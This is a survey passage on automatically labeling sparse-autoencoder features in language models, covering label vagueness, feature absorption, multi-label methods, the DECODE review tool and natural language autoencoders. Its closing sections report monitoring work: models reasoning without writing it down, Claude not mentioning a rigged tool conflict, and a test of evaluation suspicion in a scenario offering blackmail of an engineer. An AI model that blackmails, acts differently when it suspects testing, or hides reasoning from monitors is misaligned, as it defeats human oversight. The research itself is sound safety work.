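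Shuffling the labels among features shows how much of a score doesn't depend on the labels. When Huang and colleagues did this in their audit, the shuffled labels had an F1 of 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real ones, so labels were unlikely to score well by chance. They also tried to improve the results by training a small classifier on groups of neurons with similar labels. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the gain came from having more neurons to fit.

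Testing whether a dictionary's features reflect anything the model has learned requires a comparison with a random network, because shuffled labels cannot show this. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones make a stronger comparison than the untrained model, whose weights may be much larger or smaller. Heap and colleagues needed about one GPU hour per version for a model with 160 million parameters and 70 hours for one with 6.9 billion. A team that introduces a new kind of dictionary can run this comparison once, and should report results separately for features tied to a single token.

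Explainers should also be allowed to answer "no pattern." This alone may not be enough, as the mislabeled line-break feature in Puri and colleagues' study showed. A simple test is to mix sets of random passages in with the real examples and count how often the explainer labels the random sets anyway. A "no pattern" answer can also be wrong, because a feature may track something that only a longer excerpt or another corpus would reveal. It is therefore best treated as a reason to gather more examples.

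## What one sentence cannot say about a feature

Better evidence can correct a false label without making it longer. The right label for the superscript feature, for example, was no longer than the wrong ones. Other features respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing with many exceptions, and no single sentence describes them fully and clearly, whoever writes it. (A label for what activates a feature also leaves out what the feature makes the model say, which is the job of an output-side label.)

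### Words with vague boundaries

Huang and colleagues treat a label as a claim that a neuron is active on exactly the text that fits the label, so testing it requires deciding which text fits. One of their examples is "years between 2000 and 2003". In English, "between" sometimes includes the endpoints and sometimes doesn't. For a neuron that is active on all four years from 2000 to 2003, the label has perfect precision and recall if the endpoints count, but its recall drops to 0.5 if it covers only 2001 and 2002. Huang and colleagues remarked that "the explanations often need their own explanations", and in this case they counted the endpoints.

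The phrase "the year before 2002" arguably fits the label because it refers to 2001, but a neuron that responds to digits might be active only on "2002".

More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the words "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another common form is a general category followed by a special case, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. Someone reading a stored label can't ask which meaning was intended. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their audit, so the errors they counted don't include this problem.

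### Several triggers, graded strength and context

Precise wording doesn't help much when a unit responds to unrelated things. OpenAI's 2023 study listed one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, found that the neuron responds to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles before certain nouns. One sentence could list all of these, but it would be several labels joined by "or".

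Short labels also rarely indicate how strongly a feature responds to different things, and most tests don't penalize the omission. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) invented 80 features that are strongly active on one kind of text, weakly active on a second and inactive on a third. They gave each feature a correct label and a false one that swapped the strong and weak cases. On tests that check only whether a feature is active, the correct label scored higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. It scored higher for 67 when the scorer had to predict activations on a numerical scale, and for all 80 when the scorer had to rank three passages by activation.

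Context can also affect how strongly a feature activates. *Semantic Regexes* describes a GPT-2 feature that is active on days of the week within full sentences. When people tried to activate it with a single word such as "Monday", it activated only slightly. The label "days of the week" is true of this feature, but it leads readers to test it with single words instead of full sentences.

### Feature splitting

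Larger dictionaries often divide a concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. A label that is true of one feature can then fit its neighbors equally well. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that respond to tokens beginning with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. An explainer shown examples from only one of them could reasonably write "tokens beginning with L" without mentioning case.

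To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize a token's first letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. The second feature helped a lot for L but made almost no difference for N. They don't consider splitting a serious problem in itself, because the separate features are easy to identify. The labels just have to describe how the features differ, which an explainer can learn only by comparing them.

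### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to describe because it leaves arbitrary gaps in what a feature responds to. Feature 6510 in another Gemma dictionary appears to detect tokens that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on the token "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT".

Feature 1085 has taken over part of feature 6510's role. Its direction points slightly toward the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. But its activation on "short" is about five times as high as feature 6510's typically is, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information. When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant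 effect.

The SAE's training objective explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. On "short", the SAE has to reconstruct s + t. Two separate features can do this with activations of 1 each, which adds 2λ to the penalty on feature activity. A single feature with direction (s + t)/√2 can do it with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favors the single feature. The general S feature must then be inactive on "short" but still active on other S words. An encoder with weights s − t does this, because it gives 1 for s and 0 for s + t.

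Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known patterns. When the patterns occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one pattern occurred only alongside a second, more general pattern, the SAE's feature for the general pattern was inactive whenever the specific one was present.

An accurate label for feature 6510 would be "tokens beginning with S, except 'short'", followed by any other exceptions. Activating examples can't reveal these exceptions, because the feature is inactive on them. Text written to fit the label could reveal them, but only if it happened to include one of the excepted words. The label for feature 1085, "the word short", is also incomplete because it omits the feature's role in spelling.

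Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. They probably underestimated how common it is, because they counted only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect.

### Several labels for one feature

The most direct way to describe a feature with several triggers is to give it several labels. Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, starts with 1,000 excerpts of 512 tokens from the top 1% of a unit's average activations. A clustering algorithm sorts the excerpts into five groups by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each group from its 20 most activating excerpts.

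PRISM always produces five labels, even for a unit with one meaning, so the average similarity between them indicates how polysemantic the unit is. For one unit, nearly all five labels mentioned units of time. A co-author who labeled the same groups without seeing PRISM's labels mostly wrote "time measurements". The first group was an exception, but the co-author and the model still agreed on times of day and durations. For a more polysemantic neuron, they agreed on US presidents and special occasions but disagreed on other themes.

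Kopf and colleagues tested each label by generating text from it and checking whether the unit was more active on that text than on ordinary text. The table shows the average areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. The single labels come from Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label |
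|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column favors PRISM because the best of five labels will usually beat a single label. When Kopf and colleagues assigned PRISM's labels to the wrong GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and there PRISM's labels for GPT-2 XL were about as accurate as the single labels. Five equally accurate labels would be an improvement if they covered more of what activates the neuron, but this test can't show whether they do because it uses only text written from the labels.

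PRISM brought little or no gain for SAE features. The five labels for each of Gemma's features were the most similar to one another, so these features may have had fewer separate meanings to find. PRISM also chooses excerpts by their average activation over 512 tokens, which may suit sparse features badly because they are active on only a few tokens at a time.

### Weighted concepts

The linear explanations that Oikarinen and Weng developed for image networks show how strongly a unit responds to each concept. A label is a list of concepts c with weights w, and it predicts the unit's activation on an image x as

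s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit of a ResNet-50 "lobster". The unit's linear explanation was 2.45 × P(decapod crustacean | x) + 1.30 × P(wind instrument | x), where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c appears in image x. The formula predicts an activation of about 2.45 for an image that almost certainly shows a lobster and no instrument, and about 1.30 for one that shows only a saxophone. The linear explanation therefore includes a second trigger that the label "lobster" omits, and predicts that it activates the unit about half as strongly as the first.

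The method adds a concept to a label only if doing so raises the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02, up to ten concepts. Labels for the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50 averaged between four and five concepts, while those for two newer networks averaged fewer than two.

These labels predict activations better than one-word labels do, but they are poor substitutes for the units. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced each unit's real activations with the predicted ones, the average score was 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the unit's average activation. A weighted sum also can't represent a condition such as "stop, but only after a negative word", because each concept contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

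### A structured language for labels

Huang and colleagues suggested replacing ordinary English with a formal language that has fixed rules of interpretation. *Semantic Regexes* introduces such a language for features, loosely based on the regular expressions programmers use to search for patterns in text. The researchers looked through thousands of features by hand and added elements until the language could describe all of them.

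The language has three basic elements, called primitives, and several ways to modify or combine them. The table applies them to the invented feature that is active on "stop" after a negative word.

| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol (an exact string) | `[:symbol stop:]` | "stop" |
| Lexeme (all forms of a word) | `[:lexeme stop:]` | "stop", "stops", "stopped" |
| Field (a category of meaning) | `[:field negative word:]` | "don't", "never", "can't" |
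| Sequence | `[:field negative word:][:symbol stop:]` | "don't stop", "never stop" |
| Optional element | `[:field negative word:][:symbol ever:]?[:symbol stop:]` | "don't stop", "don't ever stop" |
| Context | `@{:context song lyrics:}([:symbol stop:])` | "stop", but only in song lyrics |

A vertical bar between two elements means "or". The sequence in the fourth row is an accurate label for the feature. The symbol alone would be too broad, and the difference is easy to see.

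The team compared this format with two kinds of prose label on 100 features per layer from three dictionaries, using GPT-4o mini to write and score all the labels. The structured labels were about as accurate as the prose ones. On clarity, which tests text written from the label, they were at most 5% worse in all three dictionaries, and a statistical test supported this. The evidence of equal accuracy was less consistent for the other measures.

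The structured labels were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 for prose labels written with OpenAI's prompt and 139 for those written with a version of Paulo and colleagues' prompt. They were also more consistent. When the explainer was given different random examples of the same feature, it wrote an identical structured label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for prose labels with OpenAI's prompt and 0% with Paulo and colleagues'. Consistent wording makes duplicate features easier to find. For instance, two features from different layers of Gemma had the same structured label, but their prose labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

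In a user study, 24 AI experts read labels for 12 GPT-2 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. People scored at least as well with structured labels on 9 of the 12 features.

The extra words in the prose labels sometimes misled people. One feature is active on variants of "expected to", and its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore chose, as a near miss, a sentence that only mentioned the phrase, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. But the structured label for days of the week was too terse, so people typed "Monday" alone. The prose label mentioned specific events, which prompted longer phrases and higher activations. All 12 features were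 chosen because they had accurate labels in both formats, so the study shows how well people understand good labels but doesn't measure how often labels are good.

Structure reduces vagueness but doesn't eliminate it. Fields are still named in ordinary English, so readers may disagree about whether "hardly" is a negative word. The label `[:field musician:]` described a feature that is active on famous musicians like Taylor Swift, but it also seems to cover the word "guitarist". The language also doesn't specify whether capitalization matters in a symbol. For highly polysemantic features, the explainer produced long lists of unrelated symbols, and the team states that the format does not solve polysemanticity.

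### Atomic interpretable units

All these formats describe one feature at a time. Zhang and Wang argue that people who use a dictionary to explain a model's behavior need the whole set of features to form a good system of units. Ideally, each feature would represent one concept, and no two features would represent the same one. The dictionary would also cover every concept, contain no dead features, and use only a few features on any input. They call such a set a basis of atomic interpretable units.

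Researchers tested more than 600 SAEs, paying particular attention to dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on a token, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. These shares are very uneven in real dictionaries. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active of the thousands of features contributed 7.8% of the activation on an average input.

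For each sampled feature, a scorer read the label and ranked three passages by how strongly they should activate the feature. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. Zhang and Wang interpret the lower accuracy on dominant features as hidden polysemanticity in the features that matter most. The gap is small, and 35% of the SAEs did not show it. In a follow-up on six SAEs, the gap appeared with every combination of two explainers and two scorers, but its average size ranged from 3 to 19 points. A test based on labels can't fully separate features with several meanings from features with one meaning that is hard to put into words.

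The dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. Yet their directions are similar, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the logit of "aim" by about 0.6 on average. Input-side labels for these two features could both be accurate without showing that the features have similar effects. Feature splitting, by contrast, can give two features the same label.

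### Whether some features have no human description

A stronger claim is that some features have no human description at all. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that there is a tension in Anthropic's position that many features match human concepts while some are not interpretable, and questions how anyone can tell which are which. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that some features may represent propositions, which can be true or false, instead of concepts. Kopf and colleagues note that words may be a poor way to describe complex syntactic structures or steps in an algorithm.

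Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and they treat concepts as things that have natural-language descriptions. A feature without a description is therefore not interpretable by their definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether any such features exist.

Every feature has a description in the literal sense, because the encoder's formula describes exactly when it is active, as does a complete list of the inputs that activate it. Neither helps a person much, so the more important question is whether every feature has a description that someone could read and use to predict its behavior.

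A failed label is weak evidence that no one-sentence description of the feature exists. Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons for low scores: the unit has no simple explanation, the label is bad, or the model that tests the label is bad. They suspect that the first reason explains much of why neurons score low. For dictionary features, explainers that test their own hypotheses have often found good labels where a first attempt failed. For a fifth of its features, DAFI still found no label that passed all its tests, but a different explainer might find one.

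Some features may be hard to describe because of flaws in the dictionary, but making the dictionary larger or sparser is unlikely to fix this. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, and their experiments on artificial data showed that it can occur even when the underlying patterns are perfectly clean. A different training objective might work better, and they suggest methods that account for hierarchies among features.

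Longer labels help a little. Zhang and Wang prompted an explainer to write labels of 15, 30 and 60 words for 2,240 features from 28 SAEs. The labels averaged 23, 29 and 35 words, and their ranking accuracy was 57.3%, 58.9% and 60.2%. Dominant features gained no more than others, so the word limit alone doesn't explain their lower scores. The explainer had no better evidence for the longer labels, however, and a longer label can't include exceptions that are missing from the evidence.

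The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that some features in current dictionaries have no description that is both short and accurate. A description such as "tokens beginning with S, except the following" is easy to understand, but the list of exceptions could be long.

### The cost of richer labels

Richer labels take longer to read. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live features. The table uses the median label lengths from *Semantic Regexes* and a reading speed of 1,500 characters (about 250 words) a minute, for 2,000 hours a year.

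| Label for each feature | Characters | Working years to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| One structured label | 41 | 2.7 |
| One prose label | 139 | 9.3 |
| Five prose labels | 695 | 46 |

These figures cover only reading the words, and a structured label or weighted formula may take more effort per character to understand. Several labels also take more computation to write. PRISM can give its explainer about 51,000 tokens of examples per feature, 40 times as many as Paulo and colleagues' pipeline does.

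It makes sense to let the length of a label depend on the feature. Oikarinen and Weng's rule adds a concept only when it noticeably improves the predictions. A similar rule for dictionary features could keep a short label when it predicts new activations well, and add triggers, conditions or exceptions only when they improve the predictions.

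## What people still have to read

Language models can label every feature in a dictionary, but a person who wants to know what the dictionary contains still has to read the labels. If each of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had a 20-word label, the labels would total 680 million words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take one person about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years. Labeling the same features by hand, at one minute each, would take about twelve times as long.

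Those 24 years cover only reading, at five seconds per 20-word label. To check a label, a person has to compare it with text that activates the feature. Three experts who did this with DECODE, Kim and colleagues' diagnostic tool, averaged 45 to 56 seconds per feature. At that pace, checking all 34 million labels would take 210 to 265 working years. One minute is an optimistic estimate for labeling a feature by hand, so the real saving is larger than these figures suggest. Even so, automated labeling saves a lot of human time only if people leave most labels unchecked.

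### Ways to read less

The simplest way to read less is to search. Neuronpedia gives each feature a page with its labels, scores and activating examples, and visitors can search the labels. Searching works only if the label is good. Neuronpedia's label for the feature that responds to the programming language Dart described web development, so someone searching for "Dart" could easily miss it. Users also need to have a concept in mind before they search. Kim and colleagues point out that the site offers little guidance on which of its thousands of features to inspect for errors.

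Researchers can also read the labels of only the features that are active in a case they care about. Reading a label for every feature activation on one of Chen and colleagues' prompts would take six or seven hours, but reading the 100 most influential would take about eight minutes.

Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another between the prompt and the answer, but automatic labels are often not good enough for this work. *Semantic Regexes* notes that Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who traced circuits in language models, still needed skilled people to relabel features by hand to describe their role in the network.

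*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how precise such labels have to be. Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A circuit diagram showed that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outcompeted one for "ends in 92". Labeling both features "numbers" would have been accurate, but it would have hidden why the model answered 491.

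Grouping similar labels lets people browse a dictionary without a query. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label all 36,864 features of a dictionary for SmolLM2, a small open model. Their system, Concept Explorer, converts each label into a vector representing its meaning and places similar labels close together on a map with several levels. At the coarser levels, a few labels act as landmarks, which a user can open to see the features around them. One landmark for marker symbols covered 20 features, which separated into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators. If every landmark covered 20 features, a person could survey the dictionary by reading about 1,800 labels, which would take under three hours, compared with 51 hours for all of them.

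The map shows similarity between labels, though, not between features. The prompt for GPT-5 mini marked the active tokens with angle brackets, and some of the model's labels describe the brackets as if they were part of the text, including one that refers to tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler list the brackets, probably an artifact of the prompt, among the placeholders in the marker-symbol group. They demonstrated the system on only this dictionary and did not measure whether it saves people time.

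Sampling can show how good the labels are overall. Checking 300 randomly chosen labels would take about four hours and estimate the share of bad ones to within about six percentage points. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies typically inspected about a hundred features, for which the margin is about ten points.

### DECODE

DECODE, which Kim and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is meant to extend a small number of human judgments to a whole dictionary. They tested it on 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its activation range, and a label from each of three explainers: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama scored every label by fuzzing and detection, and a third score came from comparing sentence embeddings. With three scores for each of its three labels, a feature had nine scores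 in total.

The system also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If mₖ is the number of explainers in group k and Wₖ is the total weight of the group's phrases, then

agreement = ⅓ × Σ Wₖ(mₖ − 1)/2

Suppose three explainers give the labels "months", "months and deadlines" and "formal verbs". The group for "months" contains phrases from two explainers, with weights of 1 and 0.5, so it contributes 1.5 × ½ = 0.75. The other phrases have no match and contribute nothing, so agreement is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. It would be 1 if all three explainers had written "months". Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, since explainers can share a bias.

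Experts use this evidence to put each feature into one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Retrain the dictionary |
| Well-explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | Keep the feature |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared spelling or word part | Write new labels |
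| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Write new labels |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Retrain the dictionary or drop the feature |

Experts first compare pairs of features with similar directions to find incoherent splits. They then judge whether the labels of each remaining feature are adequate, and finally decide what went wrong with the inadequate labels.

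At each stage, a classifier learns from the experts' judgments and categorizes the features they haven't seen, without reading the text or the labels. In the last two stages, for example, it uses 11 numbers that summarize each feature's scores, its activations and the agreement between explainers. DECODE first has the experts judge 20 or 30 typical cases, then cases that are hard for the classifier, and finally cases where two other classifiers disagree with it.

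Comparing labels in pairs revealed errors that nobody could have found by checking them one at a time. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate for its own feature, but the boundary between the two features was arbitrary.

### What the three experts found

Three interpretability researchers each worked through all the stages in about two hours, after a 30-minute tutorial. The table shows their results. The category counts cover all 16,384 features, and the classifier assigned nearly all of the categories.

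| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 127 | 112 | 132 |
| Judgments made | 138 | 167 | 168 |
| Features given a final category by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Macro-F1, judgments by hand | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
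| Macro-F1, classifier's judgments | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Each expert categorized less than 1% of the features by hand. Checking every feature's labels at the experts' pace would have taken 205 to 254 hours. The classifier saved nearly all of that time, but its judgments were poor.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. To calculate it, one of the paper's authors, with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8, spent about eight hours categorizing the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. This reference set is hard for the classifier because DECODE deliberately shows experts difficult cases. It also reflects one person's interpretation of the categories.

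With judgments by hand and by classifier combined, the experts scored an average of 0.37 to 0.41. A simple rule with fixed cutoffs and no human judgment had a similar average, 0.36, but made different errors. The rule recognized only 10% of the noisy features and labeled 58% of them well-explained. In their sessions, the experts recognized 67% to 87% of the noisy features but fewer of the well-explained ones than the rule did.

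Pooling all three experts' work raised the score to 0.62. This score is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because each feature in the reference set was judged by hand by at least one expert. No one has measured how accurate the pooled results are for the other 16,151 features.

All three experts judged most failures to be noisy activations. Each counted 16 to 25 noisy features and only five to nine with missed syntax or context, so the finding does not depend entirely on the classifier. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from the dictionary, so better prompts would not fix them. That may be too pessimistic about the features. A feature can look noisy in 20 examples because it is polysemantic, or because it has a clear effect on the model's output but no simple pattern in the text that activates it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds may need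 a category of their own.

The experts made little use of the automatic scores. One ignored them, another said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them. The third expert also tended to read the phrases the explainers agreed on before looking at the examples, and later reversed three judgments. Kim and colleagues recommend looking at the examples first and sending uncertain cases to more than one person. One expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would activate, which DECODE doesn't allow.

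### Translating activations directly into text

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need to label a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic start with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives the activations for a single token and describes them in text. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions eventually accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

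Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the method, explains that it was developed mainly because sparse autoencoders and similar tools produce complex results that trained researchers have to interpret. Text is easier to use. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. These descriptions led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

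The descriptions can also be wrong, and they sometimes include invented quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details. Claims that recurred across several tokens were also more likely to be true. People can check a claim about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify. Anthropic therefore advises reading for themes and confirming important findings with other methods.

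In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that investigations of bad behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

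This kind of investigation starts from a particular event, so it doesn't require a label for every feature. With direct translation, people also don't have to work out what a feature means from its examples. But direct translation provides no fixed list of features that someone could check to rule out a dangerous one, and it can produce even more text to read. Each description is hundreds of tokens long. If the average were 300 tokens, or about 225 words, reading a description for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 156 hours. Generating that much text also takes a lot of compute, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run the method on every token of a long transcript.

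To test whether Claude suspected that it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions and agreed with the model on 97%. In a scenario where Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's own written reasoning did. The passages in which Claude mentioned its suspicion were short, so few of the sampled tokens came from them, and even the descriptions of neighboring tokens did not mention it.
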